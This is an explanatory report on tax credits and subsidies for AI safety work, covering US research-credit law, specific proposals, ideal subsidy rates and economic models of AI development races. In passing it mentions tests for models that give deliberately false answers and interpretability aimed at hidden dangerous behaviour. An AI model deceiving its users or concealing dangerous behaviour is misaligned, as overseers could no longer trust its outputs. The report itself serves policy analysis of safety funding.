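# Corrective subsidies and tax credits for AI safety research and safeguards

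## What a corrective subsidy for AI safety is, and what has been proposed

A corrective subsidy is a government payment or tax reduction meant to make a firm count benefits that it would otherwise ignore. Governments already use such subsidies for rare-disease drugs and energy-efficient appliances. A subsidy for AI safety would lower the cost of safety work, which means the research, testing and safeguards, including security against theft, that reduce the harm AI systems may do. It would go mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies already pay for some safety work. The argument for a subsidy is that they do too little because much of the benefit goes to their rivals and to the public.

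Two American proposals would use the tax system to encourage AI safety. An advocacy group published one in 2025, and two legal scholars published the other in 2026.

### Externalities and prices

Economists call a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it a positive externality, or spillover. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million building a test that catches models giving deliberately false answers. The test would be worth $8 million to the developer, through fewer embarrassing failures and easier sales, and another $15 million to the public and to rivals who copy it. Society would get $23 million of value for $10 million, but the developer would lose $2 million, so it would not build the test.

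A 25% subsidy cuts the developer's cost to $7.5 million. The developer would now gain $500,000 from the project, so it goes ahead. Officials don't need to know the project exists. They set one price, and each developer weighs it against what it privately knows about its own engineers and models. This is the main appeal of a price signal over an order to do particular research.

The same calculation also shows how a subsidy can fail. If the test had been worth $12 million to the developer, it would have built the test anyway, and the $2.5 million of public money would have produced no additional safety work. If the test had been worth $5 million, a 25% subsidy would have been too small to change the developer's decision. A subsidy's value therefore depends on its additionality, meaning the safety work that would not have happened without it.

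A tax on harm can change the same decision. If the developer must pay $2.5 million whenever it releases a model without the test, building the test at a loss of $2 million is cheaper. A tax raises money and makes releasing models less profitable, so developers may release fewer of them, whereas a subsidy costs the government money and, if anything, makes the AI business slightly more profitable. Officials setting a tax must put a figure on the harm, which is hard when the harm that worries people most is a rare disaster that has not happened yet. For a subsidy, they must instead tell safety work from other work.

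Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, examine taxes and conclude that governments must match each instrument to a specific harm. They consider pitfalls such as measurement and leakage (the activity moving out of the tax's reach). Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes tax incentives to address more everyday problems, including copyright infringement and model "hallucinations" (false statements presented as fact).

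The spillover argument is much older than AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) gives it as the main justification for subsidizing research of any kind, and cites estimates that research typically returns two to four times as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. Firms racing to be first with the same invention can together spend too much, but the Service reads the evidence as showing that the positive spillovers are larger. These findings are averages across research in general, and none is specific to AI safety.

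### Deductions, credits and refundable credits

A tax deduction is an amount that a firm subtracts from its taxable income. A tax credit is an amount that it subtracts from the tax it owes, so a credit saves the firm more than a deduction of the same size. A company with $1 billion of taxable income owes $210 million at the US corporate rate of 21%. A $10 million deduction, or an exemption for $10 million of its income, would cut that bill to $207.9 million and save the company $2.1 million. A $10 million credit would cut it to $200 million and save the full $10 million.

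Neither helps a firm that owes no tax this year, except by reducing its tax in a later, profitable year. If a credit is refundable and is worth more than the tax the firm owes, the government pays the firm the difference in cash.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the 2025 plan for a 25% tax credit with an imaginary developer that has $1 billion of income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel takes 25% of that spending, $10 million, and treats it as tax-exempt income. This saves the developer $2.1 million, or 5.25% of what it spent. To provide a true 25% subsidy this way, the government would have to exempt about $47.6 million of income. Haykel offers the exemption only as one example of how the credit might work, so 25% is the natural reading of the proposed subsidy rate. But a legislator who copied the example into a bill would enact a subsidy about a fifth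 that size.

*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting AI companies deduct an extra 50% of their safety costs on top of the usual deduction. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the extra deduction would be worth 10.5 cents per dollar spent.

### What US law already gives to all research

American developers already get two tax benefits for research, and neither depends on whether the research makes a model safer or more capable.

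The first is immediate expensing. Under section 174A of the tax code, which Congress added in July 2025, a firm can deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year it pays for it. *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025), from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, explains that the rule covers tax years beginning after 2024 and treats software development as research. Between 2022 and 2024, firms had to spread the deduction over five years, starting from the middle of the first. A firm that spent $100 on research could then deduct $10 in the first year, saving $2.10 in tax. Now it can deduct all $100 in the first year and save $21. Firms must still spread the deduction for research done abroad over 15 years.

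The second benefit is the research credit in section 41, which dates from 1981 and became permanent in 2015. Firms claim a percentage of their qualifying spending above a base amount. The headline rates are 20% under the regular method and 14% under a simpler one, but the way the bases work lowers the average effective rate to 8.2%, according to the Congressional Research Service. Qualifying spending includes researchers' wages, supplies, rented computers and part of the cost of outside contractors, but generally not equipment the firm buys.

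A firm cannot take both the full deduction and the full credit on the same dollar. It must either reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a credit of 15.8% instead of 20%, which is what remains of the 20% credit after tax at 21%. If it owes too little tax to use the whole credit, it can carry the unused part forward for up to 20 years. Only firms with gross receipts under $5 million can use the credit against payroll tax instead, up to $500,000 a year. The whole credit will cost the government about $189 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

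To qualify, research must pass four tests, which the IRS lists in its *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025). In short:

- the spending must count as domestic research under section 174A
- the firm must be seeking information that is technological in nature
- it must intend to use the results in a new or improved product, process or piece of software
- substantially all of the work must be part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

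A project to make a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably can meet these tests, and so can a project to make it better at writing code. The two benefits therefore lower the cost of safety work and capability research (work whose purpose is to make AI systems more able) by the same proportion, so a company choosing between them has no tax reason to prefer safety.

The credit may even slightly disfavor safety work. It excludes research done after commercial production begins, surveys and studies, and research in the social sciences. Some safety work, such as monitoring how people misuse a model after its release, closely resembles these excluded activities.

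### The two main proposals

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, asked Republicans in Congress to include an AI tax credit in that year's budget reconciliation package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Its memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development, on top of existing research incentives. Developers would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish their findings and maintain a public safety policy. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, with technical agencies advising on definitions. It would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

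Haykel defends the plan with the externality argument, almost word for word. Safety research benefits the public but does not necessarily earn the developer anything, so a credit should give the developer part of the public's gain. On national security, Haykel accepts that the United States may need to keep its technological lead, but argues that trying to keep it adds to the commercial pressure to put capability first.

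The reconciliation package that Congress passed in July 2025 created section 174A, which gave developers a faster deduction for all domestic research. The research credit still has four parts by the Congressional Research Service's count, and none is for AI safety. Two are the general methods, one is for basic research at universities and one is for energy research.

The academic proposal, *Racing to Safety* by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (*SMU Law Review*, 2026), is broader. It combines three mechanisms: a credit for safety research, incentives for buyers of secure AI products, and recapture, which means taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety work. Its argument starts from a political situation in which the White House treats AI as a race with China and wants fewer rules, and opponents of regulation say that it would hold back only American firms.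 Tax incentives avoid that objection because they can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) describes the first two in more detail. The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Arbel points out that those companies had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He expects the same of AI developers. This is a fair answer to the objection that such rich companies need no subsidy, but it assumes that the saving, which reaches the finance department first, also reaches the people who assign engineers and computing time.

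The buyers' incentive, which Arbel calls an AI Safety Usage Credit, would go to businesses and individuals who subscribe to certified AI services. He gives the example of a 10% credit per token, the small chunk of text that developers use to measure and bill usage. A company that spent $1 million on a certified service would take $100,000 off its tax bill, and uncertified rivals would have to compete with that discount. Because the credit depends on the product and not the developer's location, it would also give foreign developers a reason to seek certification, much as American efficiency standards led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their goods.

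Arbel concedes that nobody yet has a full set of criteria for the certificate. He would begin with common-sense requirements and update them every six or twelve months. Another difficulty is that the cost of a credit on use grows with sales of certified AI, regardless of how much the developer spent on making it safe. The credit also makes AI cheaper to use in general.

The proposal has softened since its first version, a 2025 draft that included escalating tax penalties as a separate mechanism. The draft's abstract appeared in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, describes surcharges on companies that deploy systems with preventable safety risks. The published abstract keeps recapture but no longer mentions penalties. Narotzki also lists faster expensing for safety investments among the draft's incentives. Section 174A has made that incentive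 redundant for domestic research by letting every firm deduct the full expense immediately.

Other AI tax credits before Congress would subsidize worker training. The *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) would cover 30% of a firm's training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to BillTrack50's summary. The American Action Forum describes another bill that includes a 50% credit for cybersecurity training.

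### Developers A and B

Two imaginary companies, Developer A and Developer B, illustrate the choices. Each spent $400 million on qualifying safety work last year and $500 million this year, and the credit rate is 25%. They differ only in that A has ample taxable profits, while B will have none for five years.

Under existing law A already deducts its $500 million and saves $105 million. B's deduction only adds to its losses. Now suppose that Congress creates a safety credit on top, and that A keeps its ordinary deduction whole. If the credit covers all of this year's spending, each developer earns 25% of $500 million, which is $125 million. If it covers only the increase over last year, each earns 25% of $100 million, which is $25 million. The form of the benefit matters as much as the base. For the $125 million version:

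| Form of the benefit | Developer A, this year | Developer B, this year |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million of exempt income | saves $26.25 million | nothing |
| $125 million credit | saves $125 million | nothing |
| $125 million refundable credit | saves $125 million | receives $125 million in cash |

With an ordinary credit, B would have to carry its $125 million forward for at least five years before using any of it, even though it did as much safety work as A. Haykel suggests in a footnote that Congress could help developers in B's position by making the credit refundable or letting them transfer or trade it.

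## Establishing whether safety work is underprovided, and by how much

A 25% credit would pay Developers A and B for the benefits their safety work gives other people, so the rate is right only if other people receive about a quarter of the total benefit. Nobody has measured that share for AI safety, so the case for a subsidy rests on economic theory, expert opinion and some rough spending figures.

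### Who benefits from safety work

A developer gains from its own safety work when its products fail less often and customers trust it more. Rivals gain when they copy a method it publishes. They also gain when it avoids an accident, because people tend to judge an industry as a whole. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American plant owners realized that one careless operator could ruin them all, and they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. The public, including people who don't use AI, gains protection from harms such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

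This protection is a public good in the economic sense, because nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare it to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Each company or country can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing, so each is tempted to do too little. The paper also points out that some safety work makes AI more capable. A developer that shares such work may give its rivals more powerful systems as well as safer ones, and that spillover is not clearly a benefit.

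The mix of benefits differs from one kind of work to another. These ratings are rough judgments, not measurements:

| Kind of work | Benefit to the developer | Benefit to rivals | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying how a model's inner workings produce its outputs) | Moderate: helps engineers find faults | Large if the developer publishes | Large if it uncovers hidden dangerous behavior |
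| Evaluations (testing what a model can and will do) | Large for everyday reliability, small for rare dangers | Large: anyone can reuse a published test | Large for dangerous abilities |
| Misuse safeguards (blocking dangerous requests) | Moderate: fewer scandals, but some annoyed customers | Small to moderate | Large |
| Security against theft | Large: protects the company's main asset | Small | Large if thieves would misuse the model |

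### The ideal subsidy rate

Suppose a project costs C and brings total benefits of B, of which the developer keeps a share p. Society gains from the project if B is greater than C, but the developer gains only if pB is greater than C. If a subsidy pays a share s of the cost, the developer goes ahead when

pB > (1 − s)C

If s equals 1 − p, the condition becomes pB > pC, or B > C, so the developer takes on exactly those projects that are worth more than they cost. If it keeps 60% of the benefit, the ideal subsidy is 40%, and Developer A's $500 million of safety work would earn a subsidy of $200 million instead of $125 million.

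| Share the developer keeps (p) | Ideal subsidy (1 − p) | Total benefit a project needs per dollar, with no subsidy | The same, with a 25% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | $3.33 | $2.50 |
| 60% | 40% | $1.67 | $1.25 |
| 75% | 25% | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| 90% | 10% | $1.11 | $0.83 |

Without a subsidy, a developer that receives 60% of the benefit from its safety work will reject any project worth less than $1.67 in total per dollar spent. A 25% credit lowers that threshold to $1.25, which is still above the efficient level of $1. But if the developer receives 90% of the benefit, the same credit leads it to fund projects worth as little as 83 cents per dollar spent.

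Any error in p, the firm's share of the total gain to society, produces an equal error in the subsidy rate. If officials know only that p lies between 40% and 80%, the ideal subsidy could be anything from 20% to 60%. Estimates for research in general, in which society gains two to four times as much as the firm, would imply a p between 25% and 50% and a subsidy between 50% and 75%. But these estimates are averages, and a subsidy changes decisions about the next project, for which p may be very different.

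A government also has reason to set the credit rate below 1 − p, because raising tax money has its own economic cost and the credit pays for work that developers would have done anyway. A government that counts only benefits to its own residents would set the rate lower still. Suppose the developer keeps 60% of the benefit, other residents get 25% and foreigners get 15%. The country then receives 85%, so its preferred rate is 25/85, or about 29%.

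### What customers already pay for

The obvious objection to a subsidy is that p may already be close to 100%. A Fortune article on Anthropic sums up the argument as "Safety leads to sales." A company will pay more for a customer-service chatbot that doesn't invent refund policies. Trout agrees about problems of this kind. The developer that solved hallucinations would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so developers have good reason to work on them without public money.

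Car makers in the 1950s also had to judge whether safety would attract buyers. Arbel recounts that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no edge over Chevrolet, while Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, let its competitors use the design and built its brand on safety. But a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, whereas an AI safeguard that keeps someone from getting help with a biological weapon mostly protects people who are not customers. The safeguard also irritates paying customers whenever it blocks a harmless request by mistake.

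Trout therefore expects developers to neglect rare catastrophes in particular, since preventing them brings little reliable advantage over competitors. He cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which 70% said safety research deserved more or much more priority. Fewer people chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. This fits his argument, but it is only evidence of what researchers think. Trout also works for an AI insurance company and argues for mandatory insurance against catastrophes.

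*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how profit-seeking companies would handle more ordinary errors, such as toxic replies or bad legal advice. In the model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data, and competes for customers. More training reduces accidents, and the firms bear the cost of those that remain.

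The competing firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because part of each firm's gain from cutting its accident costs is business taken from the others. If enough firms sell similar enough products, they even invest more than is best for the industry and its consumers together.

The provider, by contrast, may do too little safety training. Its training improves the model for all the firms, but it earns a return only through their fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the gain. If the firms pay a flat subscription, the provider's share is simply its bargaining power, which plays the role of p. As long as the firms still do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the ideal subsidy to the provider is 1 − p, the same as in the simpler calculation above. If the firms pay per token instead, the provider's share is smaller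 and the ideal subsidy is larger.

A subsidy to the provider may not make the finished products safer, because the firms do less training as the provider does more. Total safety stays the same until the firms have stopped training altogether, so only a subsidy to the firms increases it before that point, and only a subsidy to the provider does afterward. Tsoy adds that the government could recover part of the subsidy's cost by taxing the same companies. Fines and minimum standards would also increase safety investment, but they may slow the adoption of AI.

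Frontier developers are mostly in the provider's position, so these results give some support to subsidizing them. But Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, and his main measure of welfare does not count direct harm to consumers from accidents. The finding that competing firms can overinvest is weak evidence about harms to outsiders, because neither the firms' costs nor the provider's fees reflect those harms.

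The argument for a high subsidy is strongest for exploratory research, such as the search for ways to build AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees. Trout contrasts this with small improvements to established training methods. Exploratory research has a large upfront cost that doesn't depend on how many customers the developer has, and anyone can use the results once they are public. Suppose a $100 million research program would prevent $300 million of losses, spread evenly across five developers. Each would save only $60 million, so none would pay for the program alone, even though it is worth three times its cost. With more competitors, each share would be smaller. Because each developer captures 20% of the benefit in this example, the ideal subsidy is 80%. A reliability fix for a company's own chatbot would justify a much smaller subsidy. Trout draws on studies of research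 in other industries and has no measurement of how much the benefits of AI safety research spill over to others.

### What developers and funders spend

The best figures cover philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated by the grantmaking platform Manifund on November 1, 2026, lists 13 funders whose grants total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, which is backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

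These totals are uncertain because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice when funders give to one another. Manifund lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million in commitments to technical safety, security and training people for the field. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million from Longview Philanthropy in 2026, but the November version projects $200 million. Another $250 million of the 2026 total is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

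There appears to be no audited public figure for any frontier developer's safety spending. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A headcount leaves out computing time, one of the largest costs of AI research. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on all research and development in 2024, roughly nine times what the listed philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. The $500 million that Developers A and B each spend is therefore illustrative, not an industry average.

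In July 2023 OpenAI made a public pledge that might have provided a firmer number. It set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, the team never received anything close to 20%, and company leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker finding that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

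Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. The pledge was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The episode suggests that even a public promise did not secure chips for safety researchers when product teams wanted the same ones, but it does not show how much safety research would have been best for society.

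### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones, an economist at Stanford, then imagines a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. It should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. This gives

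s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of GDP to spend on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. For a quick estimate Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, which gives 1.8%.

Jones's full model assumes diminishing returns to spending. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, it arrives in ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Halving the risk lowers this to 8.3%, and making only a fifth of the risk removable lowers it to 5.9%. Counting the welfare of one future generation raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the uncertain inputs drawn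 at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. It falls to zero when the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, compares Jones's range with global safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concludes that the United States alone should spend thousands of times more. The 2024 spending figure looks too low, since Coefficient Giving by itself committed $168 million that year.

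A bigger problem is that Jones's own result, in the March 2025 version of the paper, seems to mix units. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but in his baseline it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. In the model, spending is a share of ten years' income, but the value of life is measured in single years of consumption. With the baseline inputs and consistent units, even the first dollar buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

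This does not settle the matter the other way, because the answer depends heavily on the inputs. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other inputs unchanged, the first dollar buys about $2 of safety. A smaller version of his quick estimate also supports large spending. If raising spending by 1% reduced a 1% risk by 0.01% of its size, the gain would be worth $10 per person and would justify spending up to $1,000 per person over ten years. That is about $34 billion a year for the United States, many times what philanthropists now give. But the 0.01% figure is Jones's guess at a plausible lower bound, and nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes.

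## Checking whether cheaper safety work lowers risk when developers race

A subsidy can pay for useful safety work and still leave AI as dangerous as before, because developers choose how fast to move as well as how careful to be. *Tax incentives for AI safety* starts from the guess that a tax break would raise safety spending relative to capability spending and so ease competitive pressure. Economists have since built formal models of AI races, in which this guess holds only under certain conditions.

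### How a safety gain can disappear

Suppose a developer accepts a 2% chance of a serious accident with each release. A new safeguard halves that chance for its current model, so it releases a more capable model and goes back to 2%. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* gives reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a possible real example. The method makes AI more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. The effect is probably weaker for a company that already builds the most capable model it can, according to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

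A credit for safety spending can also free up money for capability research. Suppose a 25% credit on all safety spending leads Developer A to spend $550 million this year instead of $500 million. The credit pays $137.5 million of that, so A's own cost falls to $412.5 million. A does $50 million more safety work but also has $87.5 million left over that it can spend on capability research. A credit on only the increase over last year's $400 million would pay $37.5 million, so A would have to add $12.5 million of its own. The leftover money matters most to a developer that is short of cash, because one that can borrow easily has probably already funded the capability research it expects to be profitable.

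Developers can reassign computing time just as easily. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share-offering registration statement, which describes the company's compute (its chips and data centers) as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but the estimate relies on best-effort labels for one week.

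Finally, some safety research raises capability directly. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better research assistant. Gan asks how much the probability of catastrophe rises when a regulator has to fix a developer's split of compute before knowing how safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capability, the increase is at most 0.28 percentage points in the main tests. If it might, the increase can reach 5.9 points under one of the smaller budgets. Knowing whether safety work raises capability would remove that increase, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. The spillover also has a benefit in this model, because safety work then delays the developer less, so a regulator who knew about it could require more.

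### Cheaper compute for every developer

Armstrong and colleagues published an early race model in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes. The developer with the highest score wins. Skimping on safety raises a developer's score, and each shortcut pushes other developers to take shortcuts too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a price for compute, which makes it possible to model the effects of a subsidy.

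Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs):

performance: p = b × Xp^β

safety: s = a × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

The constants a and b measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance.

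A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. The winner collects a prize if nobody causes a disaster. If anybody does, every developer suffers a loss. Spending compute on performance therefore lowers rivals' chances of winning. When θ is positive, it also makes the developer's own system harder to keep safe.

Now suppose compute becomes cheaper and each developer doubles both uses. Safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), which is less than 1 when

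θ > α/β

Under this condition, cheaper compute lowers safety and more expensive compute raises it. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. At θ = 1.5, doubling all compute lowers the odds of causing no disaster from 9 to 1 (90%) to about 7.6 to 1 (88%). At θ = 0.5, the same doubling raises the chance from 90% to 91%. Developers do not scale both uses equally, but Jensen and colleagues found the same condition when they solved the model numerically for many combinations of inputs. They did not prove it in general or estimate θ for real AI systems.

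Unlike cheaper compute, a safety credit lowers only the price of Xs. Jensen and colleagues do not examine this case, but their equations can be solved for it. In this example, two identical developers have α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5. Each loses as much from a disaster as the prize is worth, and each starts with a 5% chance of causing one.

| Discount | Safety compute | Performance compute | Chance of a disaster |
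|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | unchanged | 9.8% |
| 25% off all compute | up 37% | up 29% | 10.1% |
| 25% off safety compute only | up 26% | up 6% | 9.1% |

The general discount raises safety compute more than performance compute, yet it makes a disaster more likely. The ratio of safety to capability spending is therefore a poor measure of whether a subsidy works. The safety-only discount reduces the risk, but developers offset part of the reduction by buying more performance. If they had kept performance constant, the chance of a disaster would have fallen to 8.9%.

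### Helping only one developer

In the model, if one developer's compute becomes almost free, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%. The developer gains such a large lead that its rivals can hardly compete, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. This result assumes that a developer wants performance only to win. A developer that values more capable AI for its own sake would keep improving performance.

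A modest subsidy can raise risk, even when it goes to the more careful developer. If cheaper compute puts a developer that fears disaster somewhat more than its rival ahead, the less worried rival cuts safety to catch up. The careful developer may not be able to make up for this, because a disaster at either company harms both. In one example, where one developer thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does, half-price compute for the *less* worried developer produced more safety at every value of θ. The aid relieved the pressure on the developer most inclined to cut safety, and the careful one cut little to keep up.

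With other inputs, helping the careful developer worked better. It is also usually better when the rival believes safety is trivially easy, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A government would have trouble telling these cases apart. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the paper, concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

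People seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player experiment in which unsafe moves paid more and advanced a player faster, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Participants who fell behind chose unsafe moves more often. The setback threatened only their own winnings, so the experiment does not show how they would act if the danger were to everyone.

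The number of developers also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading the industry's resources over more firms shifts them toward speed and raises the risk. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them even if they didn't race.

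In this model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety by letting firms work on it as well as on new capability, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The model's results also support a cautious public project, which could lead private firms to be more careful.

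### More safety spending with no limit on speed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between three developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. With this split, the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as an illustration.

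A developer that slows down gives safety research more time, but delays its own rewards and may lose the race. It accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The term κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Each developer counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, which triples the 0.25% to 0.75%. The contest adds another 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month. If the three chose their speed together, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. A safety subsidy changes none of these terms, so developers gain as much as before from being early.

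Gan then imposes a 25% safety share on every developer. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under different assumptions about speed:

| How developers set their speed | 5% safety share | 25% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| They race | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| They keep capability research at 50% | 75.0% | about 46% |
| They choose it together, with at most 12 months of delay | 47% | not reported |
| They choose it together, with no limit on delay | 5.8% | 4.1% |

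The extra safety work lowers risk by 21 percentage points, even in an unrestrained race. But the developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. The 46% figure comes from running Gan's equations with capability research held at 50%, and suggests that the faster race cancels about a quarter of the possible reduction in risk. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, the developers' response cancels 26% to 34% of the possible reduction.

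Several assumptions widen the gap between 53.6% and 4.1%. In this model, developers who coordinate nearly halt capability research. At the 5% safety share, they cut it to 0.06% of compute, and the period lasts 69 months. If they can agree to only 12 months of delay, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, not far below the chance with the larger safety share and no coordination.

The racing response may also be too strong. Developers that put 75% of their compute into research and 25% into safety have none left for customers, but they lose nothing by this because Gan does not count revenue earned during the race. Companies that need this revenue would probably speed up less. Gan also limits the benefit of safety spending by assuming that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Raising that share fivefold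 therefore makes learning only 1.6 times as fast.

The benefit of coordination also depends on how dangerous racing is to begin with. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, coordination lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce the 50% research share, so the model does not independently explain why developers race.

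In the paper on allocating compute, Gan considers a single developer that a regulator controls. Moving about 10% of its compute from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58% without delaying new capabilities. Concentrating the extra safety work early in the period lowers it to 51%. These figures don't account for rivals' responses. If the compute comes from capability research instead, safety researchers gain time, but the world also spends longer with each dangerous model. If safety researchers learned nothing, this shift would increase the risk.

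Current policy does little to limit how fast companies develop AI. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. It has no penalties and does not address the speed of development. Restraint by one company would also achieve little in Gan's model. If one developer slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the industry would get 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would produce.

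*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a more hopeful argument for funding safety research. In its model, two firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research advances. Faster safety progress makes it easier for both firms to stay at the safe pace without a government order, but it does not guarantee that they will. An all-out race can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can, because each firm expects the other to race. Restraint is also harder if firms can hide their internal models, so disclosure rules could help a research subsidy work.

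### Rewards for care and penalties for haste

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares rewards with penalties. In its model, teams choose between safe development and unsafe development, which is cheaper and faster. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, safe development is better for society once the chance of a disaster exceeds 33%. But teams copy whatever succeeds, and safe development spreads without incentives only once that chance exceeds 78%. Incentives are therefore needed to make safe development spread when the chance is between 33% and 78%.

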